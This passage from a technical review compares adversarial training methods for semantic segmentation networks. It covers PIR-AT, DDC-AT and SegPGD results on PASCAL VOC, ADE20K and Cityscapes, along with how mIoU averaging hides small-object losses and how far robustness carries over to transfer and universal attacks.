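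None of these figures includes the adversarial training of the backbone on ImageNet. With about 1.28 million images, 50 epochs and two attack steps, that would take about 190 million gradient computations. Each is much smaller than in segmentation training because the images are smaller and there is no segmentation decoder. Developers can skip this stage if another group has published a robust classifier with the architecture they need. Otherwise, they have to do this training themselves or train for longer from an ordinary backbone.

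### The same comparison on ADE20K

Croce and colleagues believe their robust networks for ADE20K were the first. The table gives class-wise mIoU on clean images and under SEA, followed by pixel accuracy under SEA at the two smaller radii.

| Network | Starting backbone | Steps | Epochs | Clean mIoU | mIoU, 4/255 | mIoU, 8/255 | mIoU, 12/255 | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
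| UPerNet | Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| | Robust | 2 | 128 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 45.9 | 5.9 |
| | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 52.2 | 24.6 |
| | Robust | 5 | 32 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 56.2 | 30.6 |
| | Robust | 5 | 128 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 55.5 | 26.4 |
| Segmenter | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 26.8 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 49.0 | 25.1 |
| | Robust | 5 | 32 | 26.0 | 14.2 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 55.5 | 34.2 |
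| | Robust | 5 | 128 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 55.3 | 33.3 |

With five steps and 128 epochs, starting from the robust backbone instead of the ordinary one raises mIoU at 4/255 from 12.8% to 17.2% for UPerNet and from 11.1% to 14.9% for Segmenter, a relative gain of about a third for both. Training for 32 epochs from the robust backbone also gives higher mIoU at every attack radius than training for 128 epochs from the ordinary one, with a quarter of the computation. The shorter schedule's clean mIoU is about a point lower.

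Longer training from the robust backbone helped on some measures but not others. The UPerNet trained for 32 epochs classifies more pixels correctly under attack than the one trained for 128, by 0.7 points at 4/255 and 4.2 points at 8/255. The extra 96 epochs mainly improved mIoU, from 25.2% to 31.7% on clean images and from 13.7% to 17.2% at 4/255. The network may gradually lose some of the backbone's robustness as it learns the rarer classes, but nobody has tested this. For Segmenter, the two schedules differ by less than a point under attack.

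Even the best of these networks have limited robustness, especially on ADE20K. The PIR-AT UPerNet keeps 54% of its clean mIoU on ADE20K at 4/255 and 15% at 8/255, while the corresponding network on PASCAL VOC keeps 86% and 46%.

### Architecture and backbone size

Croce and colleagues trained the following networks on PASCAL VOC for 50 epochs with five attack steps. ConvNeXt-S is the next size up from ConvNeXt-T. The scores under attack again come from SEA.

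| Network | Starting backbone | Clean mIoU | mIoU, 4/255 | mIoU, 8/255 | mIoU, 12/255 | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | Robust | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Ordinary | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Robust | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 | 88.6 | 71.7 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S | Ordinary | 74.6 | 61.6 | 30.5 | 4.3 | 88.1 | 68.5 |
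| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S | Robust | 76.6 | 66.0 | 36.4 | 6.2 | 89.1 | 71.0 |

The PSPNet is far behind, even though it started from a robust backbone. At 8/255, the UPerNet that started from an ordinary ConvNeXt-T scores 28.2% mIoU, two and a half times as much as the PSPNet. The choice of network can therefore matter more than the choice of starting weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since the backbone, decoder, optimiser and learning rate all differ. The PSPNet's ResNet-50 backbone is a likely cause. It is similar to ConvNeXt-T in parameter count and computation, but its robust version scores 35.0% on attacked ImageNet images, compared with 49.5% for the robust ConvNeXt-T.

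A larger backbone helped much less. Moving from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S raised mIoU at 8/255 by about two points with either kind of starting weights, and with robust weights it slightly lowered accuracy. The gain may not be real, because under Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks, the smaller PIR-AT network scored 32.8% mIoU and the larger one 32.7%. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the larger network, because its robust classifier had trained on ImageNet for 50 epochs, while the smaller one's had trained for 300.

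On ADE20K, Croce and colleagues also trained a PIR-AT UPerNet with ConvNeXt-S. At 4/255 it scored 56.8% accuracy and 17.9% mIoU, compared with 55.5% and 17.2% for ConvNeXt-T. At 8/255 the ConvNeXt-S network scored 28.7% and 5.4%. The Segmenter is less than half the size of the ConvNeXt-T UPerNet, and its robust ViT-S classifier is less accurate on attacked ImageNet images than the ConvNeXt-T classifier (44.4% against 49.5%). But at 8/255 the Segmenter classifies 33.3% of pixels correctly, more than either UPerNet, so a more robust classifier does not always lead to a more robust segmentation network.

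### Comparisons that change one factor and comparisons that change several

The evidence is strongest where everything except one choice stayed fixed. The next table lists the main comparisons, with robust class-wise mIoU in percent.

| Comparison | What changes | Change in robust mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| SegPGD training on half or all images, Cityscapes PSPNet | Share of attacked images | 0.01 to 20.29 at 8/255 |
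| 2 or 5 steps, ordinary backbone, 50 epochs, VOC UPerNet | Attack steps | 0.1 to 59.0 at 4/255 |
| 50 or 300 epochs, ordinary backbone, 2 steps, VOC UPerNet | Epochs | 0.1 to 59.6 at 4/255 |
| Ordinary or robust backbone, 5 steps, 50 epochs, VOC UPerNet | Initialisation | 59.0 to 64.9 at 4/255 |
| Ordinary or robust backbone, 5 steps, 128 epochs, ADE20K UPerNet | Initialisation | 12.8 to 17.2 at 4/255 |
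| PIR-AT PSPNet or PIR-AT UPerNet, VOC | Backbone, decoder, optimiser, learning rate | 47.7 to 64.9 at 4/255 |
| DDC-AT or PIR-AT, VOC PSPNet | Share of attacked images, steps, radius, initialisation, learning rate, extra branches | 0.0 to 47.7 at 4/255 |

The comparison with DDC-AT is the most likely to mislead. Croce and colleagues write that PIR-AT consistently outperforms ordinary adversarial training on PSPNet, UPerNet and Segmenter. They show this with matched runs for UPerNet and Segmenter, but for PSPNet they compare only with other groups' networks, which started from ordinary backbones and trained on half-adversarial batches. The PSPNet result therefore shows that the full set of changes works, but not how much the robust backbone contributes.

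Croce and colleagues trained at a radius of 4/255 and Halmosi and colleagues at about 8/255, but neither group varied the radius while keeping the other training choices fixed. Starting from a robust backbone may make it unnecessary to attack every training image, but neither group tested such a backbone with half-adversarial batches.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually do worse on clean images than ordinary ones. With PIR-AT on PASCAL VOC, clean mIoU falls by 2.0 points, from 77.2% to 75.2%, for the five-step network that Croce and colleagues recommend. Matyasko and colleagues also measured 75.2% when they tested the released network. Croce and colleagues call the drop negligible and report it as 77.2% to 75.9%, which slightly understates it because 75.9% belongs to the two-step network in their comparison of schedules. A 2.0-point drop is still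 small for a network that keeps most of its performance under attack at 4/255.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more on ADE20K. The same UPerNet reaches a clean mIoU of 41.1% with ordinary training and 31.7% with five-step PIR-AT, a drop of 9.4 points, or nearly a quarter. When adversarial training starts from an ordinary backbone, the drop is 15 points. The PIR-AT network's clean score was much higher after 128 epochs than after 32, so longer training might narrow the gap further, but Croce and colleagues did not go beyond 128 epochs.

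Training with more attack steps usually lowers performance on clean images. With a robust backbone, going from two steps to five lowered clean mIoU from 34.7% to 31.7% on ADE20K, but only from 75.9% to 75.2% on PASCAL VOC. In 2026, Song and colleagues found larger losses with ResNet-50 networks. Their DeepLabv3 scored 76.2% on clean PASCAL VOC images after ordinary training, 71.8% after PGD training with three steps and 65.8% with seven. Training with their own attack, EroSeg, gave 73.5% with three steps and 71.5% with seven. However, Gu and colleagues had earlier found almost no change between three and seven steps of PGD with a PSPNet on PASCAL VOC.

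Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the early segmentation networks reported as robust were not. These networks were almost as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images, whereas experience with classifiers suggested that robustness would reduce clean accuracy. Their ten attacks confirmed the suspicion for all the half-adversarial networks. The two-step UPerNet of Croce and colleagues was similar, with no loss of accuracy on clean images and no robustness.

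The loss of clean accuracy does not reliably predict the gain in robustness. When Halmosi and colleagues trained a PSPNet on PASCAL VOC with half-adversarial SegPGD batches, its clean mIoU was 17 points below that of the ordinary network, and its mIoU under attack was 0.02%. In their tests, the smaller PIR-AT UPerNet scored 72.1% on clean images, only 0.4 points less than an ordinary one, and 32.8% under the ten attacks. They still judge its robustness to be very low, because its image-wise mIoU, which gives small objects more weight, falls much further.

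How much clean performance a network loses also depends on how it was trained. On PASCAL VOC, the PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on PGD-attacked images has a clean mIoU of 24.3%. The PIR-AT PSPNet was also trained only on attacked images, but it scores 68.9% on clean images and about twice the other network's mIoU under attack at 8/255. Differences in test procedure account for only a few points of the 45-point gap in clean mIoU, so training only on attacked images does not have to ruin clean performance. The PIR-AT network used a robust backbone, two more attack steps, half the training radius and a much lower learning rate, and the published results do not show which of these helped most.

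### Stronger attacks and newer networks

The PIR-AT scores have changed little under newer attacks. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues attacked two of the released networks, chosen as the strongest robust networks in their study for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. They used their own ensemble of TsallisPGD attacks, each with a different fixed value of the loss parameter $q$. The table compares accuracy / class-wise mIoU under this ensemble and under SEA.

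| Network | Radius | SEA | Ensemble of fixed $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | 4/255 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 88.6 / 64.4 |
| | 8/255 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 71.2 / 36.3 |
| | 12/255 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 27.2 / 7.3 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter with ViT-S | 4/255 | 55.3 / 14.9 | 55.2 / 15.9 |
| | 8/255 | 33.3 / 5.4 | 32.9 / 6.5 |
| | 12/255 | 8.9 / 1.1 | 8.3 / 1.4 |

The new ensemble lowered accuracy by less than a point in every case. It reduced mIoU less than SEA did in five of the six cases, probably because none of its attacks gives extra weight to rare classes. DDC-AT's scores, by contrast, collapsed once other groups used stronger attacks. Scores that barely change under an independent ensemble are good evidence of robustness, although a stronger attack could still lower them.

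The lower figure in each row is the best available estimate for these networks on the cropped images that both groups used. At 8/255, the PASCAL VOC network keeps at most 71.2% accuracy and 34.6% mIoU, and the ADE20K network keeps at most 32.9% accuracy and 5.4% mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues ran their ten attacks on whole images and reduced the PASCAL VOC network's mIoU to 32.8%.

Robust training is less advanced on Cityscapes. Croce and colleagues did not train on it, so their results do not show how much a robust backbone would help there. The strongest robust network that Matyasko and colleagues used on Cityscapes was DDC-AT, and their attack ensemble reduced its mIoU to 1.1% at a radius of only 1/255. The fully adversarial SegPGD networks of Halmosi and colleagues did much better against an attack ensemble, with about 20% mIoU for PSPNet and 21% for DeepLabv3 at 8/255. However, their clean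 mIoU of 31% to 33% is about half that of ordinary networks, which would make them hard to use on real streets.

Newer training methods are hard to compare with these results. EroSeg-AT, the 2026 method of Song and colleagues, has no scores under an ensemble attack. *Robust SAM* (2025) defends the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a foundation model that outlines whatever object a user points to. It adapts only a small share of the model's parameters, using singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simpler components. In the paper's opening example, an attack reduces the overlap between SAM's mask and the correct one to 0.26, while the adapted model keeps 0.98. This approach may protect models that are too large for full adversarial training, with less computation. But SAM draws masks for prompted objects and does not assign a class to every pixel, so its scores are not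 comparable with class-wise mIoU on PASCAL VOC or ADE20K.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses the PIR-AT UPerNet as its example of what training can achieve, and concludes that segmentation methods still fall significantly short of being reliable under attack. Croce and colleagues list several techniques that have made image classifiers more robust but that they did not try for segmentation, including using unlabelled and synthetic training data, and perturbing the network's weights as well as the images during training. Matyasko and colleagues plan to use their own attack in adversarial training. Earlier attempts to train with stronger segmentation attacks had mixed results, so a better attack alone may not improve on PIR-AT.

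## What do average scores hide about small objects and the foreground?

An attack can make a network miss a distant pedestrian in a street scene while barely changing its accuracy or class-wise mIoU, because the pedestrian covers so few pixels. Halmosi and colleagues therefore also scored networks image by image, and the PIR-AT networks did much worse on this measure. Under attack on PASCAL VOC, the smaller PIR-AT network keeps 45% of its clean class-wise mIoU but only 18% of its clean image-wise mIoU. They suggest that these networks are robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. This may be right, but they did not measure object size, and most of the fall in the image-wise score seems to have another cause.

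### Two birds and two averages

Class-wise mIoU pools the pixels of a class over the whole test set before dividing intersection by union, so large objects dominate the score. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Cityscapes, in which a nearby car's side mirror covers about 2,000 pixels, twice as many as a whole car in another image.

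Image-wise mIoU divides within each image and then averages over the $N$ images:

$$\text{image-wise mIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|C_n|}\sum_{c \in C_n} \frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}},$$

where $C_n$ is the set of classes that count in image $n$.

Suppose one image shows a bird of 90,000 pixels and another a bird of 1,000 pixels. Under attack, the network segments the large bird perfectly and labels all of the small one as background. The class-wise IoU for "bird" is 90,000/91,000, or 98.9%. The IoU is 100% in the first image and 0% in the second, so the image-wise average for "bird" is 50%.

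If the attack erases the large bird instead, the class-wise IoU is 1.1%, but the image-wise average is still 50%. A low image-wise score therefore does not by itself show that the missing objects were small. If both birds are in the same image and the attack erases the small one, the image-wise score also hides the loss, because it pools the birds' pixels and is again 98.9%.

To separate objects within an image, Wang and colleagues compute a score for each object. The correct and missed pixels of object $k$ are easy to count, but a false positive belongs to no particular object. They divide the false positives of the class, $FP$, in proportion to the objects' sizes $S_k$:

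$$\text{IoU}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FN_k + \frac{S_k}{\sum_j S_j}FP}.$$

With both birds in one image, this gives 100% and zero, and an average of 50%.

### Classes that are not in the image

Most PASCAL VOC images contain only one or two of the twenty object classes, so an image's score depends on how absent classes are counted. Wang and colleagues leave out any class missing from the image's ground truth, even if the network predicts it somewhere. Neither the paper by Halmosi and colleagues nor its supplement gives a rule. Their printed formula divides by the total number of classes, but their code must skip classes that appear in neither the ground truth nor the prediction. If those classes scored zero, an image with background and one object class could score at most 2/21, or 9.5%, yet they report 70.7% for an ordinary PSPNet on clean images. Those classes can't count as perfect either,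 because ordinary networks score 0.00% under attack.

It is less clear how the code treats a class that the network predicts but the image doesn't contain. If such a class gets an IoU of zero, a single stray pixel can lower the image's score sharply. For example, an image with an IoU of 95% for background and 85% for a bird scores 90%. If the network labels one pixel "sheep", the score drops to 60%, although accuracy hardly changes.

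The scores that Halmosi and colleagues computed on object pixels alone suggest that the code does work this way. With the background pixels removed, an image with one object class should score the share of its object pixels that the network labels correctly. The ordinary PSPNet labels 87.6% of object pixels correctly on clean images, but its image-wise score is 43.4%, almost exactly half. This would happen if "background" were counted in the average as zero whenever the network labelled part of an object as background. But the paper says that it leaves out the background's IoU, so its image-wise foreground scores are hard to interpret.

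### The image-wise scores of the PIR-AT networks

The table shows PASCAL VOC mIoU (%) on clean images and under the ten attacks at 8/255. The PSPNets were trained on fully adversarial batches.

| Network | Class-wise, clean | Class-wise, attacked | Image-wise, clean | Image-wise, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | 72.49 | 0.00 | 73.33 | 0.00 |
| PIR-AT UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | 72.09 | 32.79 | 74.07 | 13.20 |
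| PIR-AT UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S | 73.53 | 32.66 | 75.11 | 12.89 |
| PSPNet, PGD | 24.31 | 5.37 | 37.01 | 11.35 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD | 23.27 | 5.88 | 36.10 | 13.31 |

The PIR-AT networks are five to six times as robust as the PSPNets when measured by class-wise mIoU, but the PSPNet trained with SegPGD scores slightly higher than both PIR-AT networks on image-wise mIoU.

Halmosi and colleagues also plotted histograms of single-image scores. Under attack, the histograms for the larger PIR-AT network and the SegPGD PSPNet look very similar, with many images scoring very low. The researchers suggest that the PIR-AT network may have learned to protect the largest objects, which keeps the pooled score high, while the attacks remove smaller objects and lower the scores of many images.

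They illustrate this with the predicted maps for two attacked bird photographs. The small birds disappear completely, while the large bird is better preserved, especially with the smaller PIR-AT network. These two photographs are their only direct evidence about object size. They did not group the objects in the validation set by area or count how many of each size remained in the predictions.

### A nearly harmless attack causes most of the drop

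The supplement by Halmosi and colleagues lists the scores for each attack separately, so readers can check the paper's explanation. The table shows the scores for the smaller PIR-AT network.

| Images | Accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.75% | 72.09% | 74.07% |
| Weakest of the ten attacks | 92.37% | 69.07% | 20.02% |
| All ten attacks | 71.84% | 32.79% | 13.20% |

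The weakest attack lowers the network's accuracy by only 0.4 points and its class-wise mIoU by only 3, but it lowers image-wise mIoU by 54 points, almost nine tenths of the total drop in that score. From there, the stronger attacks cut class-wise mIoU by more than half and image-wise mIoU by only a third.

Lost small objects cannot explain an average IoU of 20%. At 92% accuracy, background IoU is typically around 90% or higher, so an image with background and one object class would still score about 45% if the network missed the object completely. For the average to fall to 20%, the metric must also penalise predictions of classes that are not in the image, or the code must have scored the attacked images differently from the clean ones. The first explanation would require about seven wrongly predicted classes in a typical image, which is a lot for an attack that changes so few pixels.

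Halmosi and colleagues also report that image-wise mIoU under attack is lower than class-wise mIoU only for the PIR-AT networks. However, ordinary UPerNets also score lower image-wise under some individual attacks. Under the attack in the middle row of the table, the ordinary UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone scores 17.0% class-wise and 9.3% image-wise, whereas the ordinary PSPNet scores 4.6% and 11.6%. The low image-wise scores may therefore come from the architecture, or from how the code scored this group of networks, rather than from robust training.

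So the gap between 32.8% and 13.2% does not measure size bias, but the PIR-AT networks may still treat small and large objects differently.

### How to measure size bias directly

A direct test would compare how many pixels are still labeled correctly under attack for objects of different sizes. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposed a suitable score, instance-aware mIoU, which rates each object individually and can report small and large objects separately. In an experiment with the dogs in PASCAL VOC, the paper found that ordinary mIoU barely fell as predictions for small dogs got worse, but fell quickly as predictions for large dogs did. The instance-aware score fell steadily in both cases.

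The test would also need a clean baseline, because small objects are harder to segment even without an attack. *A Novel Benchmark for Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that smaller cars had lower and more variable IoU on clean images, and suggests that geometry may be the cause. Small objects have a larger share of their pixels near the edge, where segmentation is least certain. If the two birds in the example were squares, a border two pixels wide would cover about 3% of the large one and 24% of the small one. An attack that only moved every outline inwards by two pixels would therefore lower the small bird's IoU much more, even though the network still labelled most of that bird correctly. A fair test would separate this edge effect from cases where a whole object disappears from the prediction.

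### How much of the score is background?

Halmosi and colleagues found a clearer weakness by scoring only the pixels that belong to objects. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in PASCAL VOC and can hide heavy losses on the objects. Each cell below gives the clean score, then the score under the ten attacks, in percent.

| Network | Accuracy, all pixels | Accuracy, object pixels | Class-wise mIoU, all pixels | Class-wise mIoU, object pixels |
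|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIR-AT, ConvNeXt-T | 92.75 / 71.84 | 86.39 / 52.99 | 72.09 / 32.79 | 79.68 / 43.14 |
| PIR-AT, ConvNeXt-S | 93.10 / 70.57 | 88.53 / 55.50 | 73.53 / 32.66 | 81.76 / 43.76 |
| PSPNet, PGD | 79.26 / 39.25 | 40.59 / 8.15 | 24.31 / 5.37 | 25.10 / 4.50 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD | 79.12 / 46.15 | 38.46 / 9.06 | 23.27 / 5.88 | 23.59 / 4.98 |

The fully adversarial PSPNets recognise background much better than objects. On clean images they label only about 40% of object pixels correctly, while their overall accuracy implies that they label about 93% of background pixels correctly. Under attack, they miss nearly all the objects.

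The PIR-AT networks are much better and still label more than half of the object pixels correctly. Under attack, the larger network is less accurate overall but more accurate on objects, so a developer who cares about objects might prefer it.

Leaving out background pixels raises class-wise mIoU for the PIR-AT networks, from 32.8% to 43.1% for the smaller one. It also removes false positives such as sky labeled "bird" from the score, so the rise doesn't mean that objects are safer than the background. Foreground accuracy and mIoU therefore can't be used to detect false objects that an attack causes a network to predict in the background.

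*On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) reports a similar contrast for the Segment Anything Model (SAM) without adversarial training. A PGD attack at 1/255 lowered accuracy on foreground pixels from 63% to 49% but raised accuracy on background pixels from 99.1% to 99.6%, so an average over all pixels would hardly have changed.

Image-wise mIoU can give the background more weight than class-wise mIoU does. On PASCAL VOC, background is one of 21 classes in the class-wise mean, but it counts for half of the image-wise score in an image with one object class. If background covers 74% of such an image, a program that labels every pixel "background" scores 37% on that image, while its class-wise mIoU over the whole dataset is about 3.5%. The fully adversarial PSPNets have image-wise scores of 36% to 37% on clean images.

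### The opposite pattern on Cityscapes

On Cityscapes, image-wise mIoU under attack is slightly higher than class-wise mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues report these results for PSPNet, in percent.

| Training | Class-wise, clean | Class-wise, attacked | Image-wise, clean | Image-wise, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.28 | 0.00 | 52.57 | 0.00 |
| PGD, fully adversarial | 32.74 | 16.37 | 33.13 | 17.64 |
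| SegPGD, fully adversarial | 31.19 | 20.29 | 32.41 | 22.67 |

On Cityscapes, the image-wise average can hide the loss of small objects. Road, buildings and vegetation appear in nearly every street scene, so they carry more weight in this average than in the class-wise one, where a rare class such as "train" counts as much as "road". A network that loses the rare classes but keeps the common ones can therefore score higher image-wise than class-wise, even if it misses every distant pedestrian. The ordinary network already shows a 14-point gap in the other direction on clean images, so on this dataset too, the gap under attack should be compared with the clean one.

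The comparison with PASCAL VOC also involves different networks, because Croce and colleagues did not train PIR-AT networks on Cityscapes. The PSPNets that Halmosi and colleagues trained score higher image-wise than class-wise under attack on both datasets.

### Choosing a score for the purpose

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting several scores, because each treats something different as equally important.

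| Score | What has equal weight | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | Pixels | Rare classes and small objects |
| Class-wise mIoU | Classes | Small objects in classes that also have large ones |
| Image-wise mIoU | Images | Rare classes, and small objects beside large ones of the same class |
| Image-wise IoU averaged per class, then over classes | Classes, and images within a class | Small objects beside large ones of the same class |
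| Object-wise IoU averaged per class, then over classes | Classes, and objects within a class | Which object a false positive belongs to |

Class-wise mIoU is useful for comparing results with earlier work and checking whether a network no longer recognizes whole classes. Image-wise scores better reflect an attacker's goal, as Halmosi and colleagues argue, because an attacker usually wants to ruin a particular image rather than lower a dataset average. For a car that must notice distant pedestrians, the most relevant score would be the share of small pedestrians the network still detects under attack, with false alarms reported separately.

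Wang and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network without attacks and found that class-wise and image-wise scores ranked them in nearly the same order. The two rankings no longer agree for the attacked networks on PASCAL VOC, so the choice of average matters more there.

They also propose worst-case scores, which average only the lowest-scoring images of each class. Using only the worst 1% is probably too severe for attacked networks, since all 15 networks scored zero even with clean images on PASCAL Context, a dataset with more detailed labels. Their broader version averages the results for the worst 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, which would give low scores extra weight and still separate weak networks from stronger ones.

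### Why class-balanced attacks don't correct for size

The balanced masked loss of Croce and colleagues corrects for rare classes but not for small objects, since a pixel of a small bird has the same weight as a pixel of a large one. If every pixel in a 473 by 473 image has equal weight, a bird of 1,000 pixels accounts for 0.4% of the total. An attack on image-wise mIoU could give each class in the image the same total weight, which would raise the bird's share to half if the only other class is background. None of the ten attacks that Halmosi and colleagues ran does this, so one that did could lower the score further.

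Ordinary adversarial training has the same imbalance. PIR-AT trains on a cross-entropy loss that counts every pixel equally, so the large bird contributes up to 90 times as many terms as the small one. The training attack can also increase the loss more by targeting large regions, so the network may rarely train against strong attacks on small objects. This is a plausible cause of size bias, if the bias is real.

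A natural remedy would be to weight the loss by object size in the training attack, the weight update or both. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of loss affects image-wise and object-wise scores, but they worked with clean images. The foreground weighting in Song and colleagues' EroSeg attack puts more emphasis on objects in general, but large objects still have more influence than small ones.

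## Does the protection extend to attacks the network was not trained on?

Adversarially trained segmentation networks have been tested against only some of the attacks they were not trained on. The PIR-AT networks hold up well against perturbations generated using other networks, and a 2018 comparison on Cityscapes covers universal perturbations. The papers on DDC-AT, SegPGD-AT and PIR-AT report no tests against printed patches, bad weather or camera noise, so their results don't show whether the protection extends to these.

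### Attacks inside and outside the radius

Adversarial training prepares a network for every perturbation that keeps each colour value within the radius. Some unfamiliar attacks search this same set in a different way, for example by computing the perturbation on another network or by using one pattern for all images. If the worst perturbation in the set left a network with 60% accuracy, none of these attacks could push it lower. But measured scores are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy, so a new search method may still find more damaging perturbations.

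A sticker or fog changes some colour values by far more than the radius allows, so a high score inside the radius doesn't guarantee that the network will segment such images correctly.

Developers usually train against untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks can also stay within the radius. Croce and colleagues show examples at 2/255 in which the attack tries to turn the whole map into "grass" or "sky". An ordinary network's map changes completely, while a PIR-AT UPerNet's map barely changes. The paper gives pictures but no scores, and this kind of target requires changing the predicted label of nearly every pixel. An attacker who wants to erase one pedestrian needs to change far fewer labels, which would barely lower average scores.

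### Perturbations borrowed from another network

Croce and colleagues tested their PIR-AT Segmenter for ADE20K against transfer attacks, using two substitute networks with the same architecture. One was trained ordinarily, and the other was trained adversarially from an ordinary backbone. The table gives accuracy / class-wise mIoU in percent. On clean images the PIR-AT network scores 69.1 / 28.7.

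| Source of the perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Segmenter | 68.8 / 28.3 | 68.6 / 28.0 | 68.3 / 27.8 |
| Adversarially trained Segmenter | 66.3 / 26.0 | 63.1 / 23.8 | 57.4 / 19.9 |
| The PIR-AT network itself (SEA) | 55.3 / 14.9 | 33.3 / 5.4 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

Perturbations generated on the ordinary network do almost no harm, even at three times the training radius. Those from the adversarially trained network do more harm, but at 8/255 they lower mIoU by only 4.9 points, compared with 23.3 for the direct attack.

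SEA, in the last row, has an advantage because it combines three attacks, while the transferred perturbations come from masked cross-entropy alone. But a direct attack with only masked cross-entropy still lowers mIoU to 8.5% at 8/255, compared with 23.8% for perturbations transferred from the better substitute.

The ordinary Segmenter is an easy substitute to fool. Ordinary networks typically fail at perturbations of around 1/255, so an attack on one can succeed by exploiting weaknesses that a robust network no longer has. A second, separately trained PIR-AT network would probably be a better substitute, but Croce and colleagues did not try one.

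### What weak transfer says about gradient masking

Croce and colleagues take these results as further evidence that PIR-AT is robust. The direct attack did far more damage than the transferred perturbations, so the network's own gradients must be useful for finding damaging perturbations.

The borrowed perturbations could still be an imperfect check. They reveal masking only if they happen to work against the target, and they cannot reveal damaging perturbations that both attacks miss.

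A network can pass the check and still have almost no robustness. Gu and colleagues computed 100-step attacks on a PSPNet trained with three steps of PGD and applied them to DeepLabv3 networks on PASCAL VOC. The DDC-AT network scored 14.9% mIoU under the transferred PGD perturbations, 11.9% under the transferred SegPGD perturbations, and 11.0% under a direct PGD attack. It passed the check because the direct attack did the most damage, as it should when gradients are informative. Yet Halmosi and colleagues later reduced the same kind of network's score to almost zero with their ten attacks. The SegPGD-AT network failed the check because transferred perturbations harmed it more than direct PGD did.

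These transferred attacks also did far more damage than those on the PIR-AT Segmenter. The DeepLabv3 trained with three-step PGD fell from 75.0% on clean images to 12.4% under SegPGD perturbations made on another network, so an attacker could have defeated it without access to its gradients. The datasets and networks differ, but the contrast is consistent with the collapse of half-adversarial networks under stronger direct attacks.

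Croce and colleagues say that gradient masking is typically not an issue for adversarially trained networks, but this depends on the attack used in training. Gu and colleagues describe earlier work in which training classifiers with a plain single-step attack caused masking. Those classifiers resisted only single-step attacks, and some scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. PIR-AT trains with two or five attack steps, and the accuracy of its networks falls to zero as the attack radius grows, which is a further sign that their gradients are informative.

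A query-based attack would be a more direct check. It tries changes to the image and keeps those that lower the score, using only the network's output, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. Croce and colleagues left such an attack out of SEA because they consider designing an efficient one for segmentation a research problem in itself. The later attack ensembles that Halmosi and colleagues and Matyasko and colleagues ran on PIR-AT networks also rely on gradients.

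### Newer transfer attacks

Adversaries have better transfer methods than the one Croce and colleagues used, such as SegTrans, the 2025 method that blacks out parts of the image during the attack. Song and colleagues ran their main tests of it on ordinary networks. With an FCN as the substitute, it lowered the mIoU of a DeepLabv3+ on PASCAL VOC from 75.6% to 13.0%, while plain PGD lowered it only to 37.7%.

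Part of this lead may come from larger perturbations. The radius was 8/255 for every method, but Song and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how much an image has changed. Their figures correspond to a typical change of about 7.5 colour levels for SegTrans and 3.3 for PGD. PGD therefore used less than half of its allowed change, and might have transferred better with larger or more steps.

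They also tested SegTrans on DeepLabv3+ networks they had adversarially trained with FGSM and SegPGD. They write that this training slightly weakens the attack and that mIoU stays below 40%, but a limit that high doesn't show that the effect is slight. The undefended network scored between 13% and 18% under attack, depending on the substitute, so a score near 40% would mean that adversarial training had prevented a large part of the damage. They also don't report the training radius or the share of attacked images. Nobody has reported SegTrans results for a PIR-AT network, and the weak transfer in the ADE20K test does not rule out that SegTrans would transfer better.

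### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation, the same pattern for every image, needs no computation at the moment of attack, which makes it more practical against a moving car than a fresh perturbation for each video frame. Metzen and colleagues compute it with a targeted attack that averages the gradient over $m$ training images:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(x_k+\delta^{(t)}),\, y_k^{\text{target}}\big)\right)\right).$$

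The pattern may fit the training images too closely and fail on new ones, so it is built from repeated tiles, and the gradient is averaged over the tiles as well. The number of images matters a great deal. The adversary can use unlabelled images because the method needs no ground truth. However, more images require more computation and more queries to the network, and the extra queries might reveal the adversary.

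Gu and colleagues expect universal perturbations to be weaker than those made for a single image, because universal ones have to satisfy more constraints. At the same radius, the best universal attack cannot be stronger than the best per-image attack, since an adversary who can choose a separate perturbation for each image can also choose the same one for all of them.

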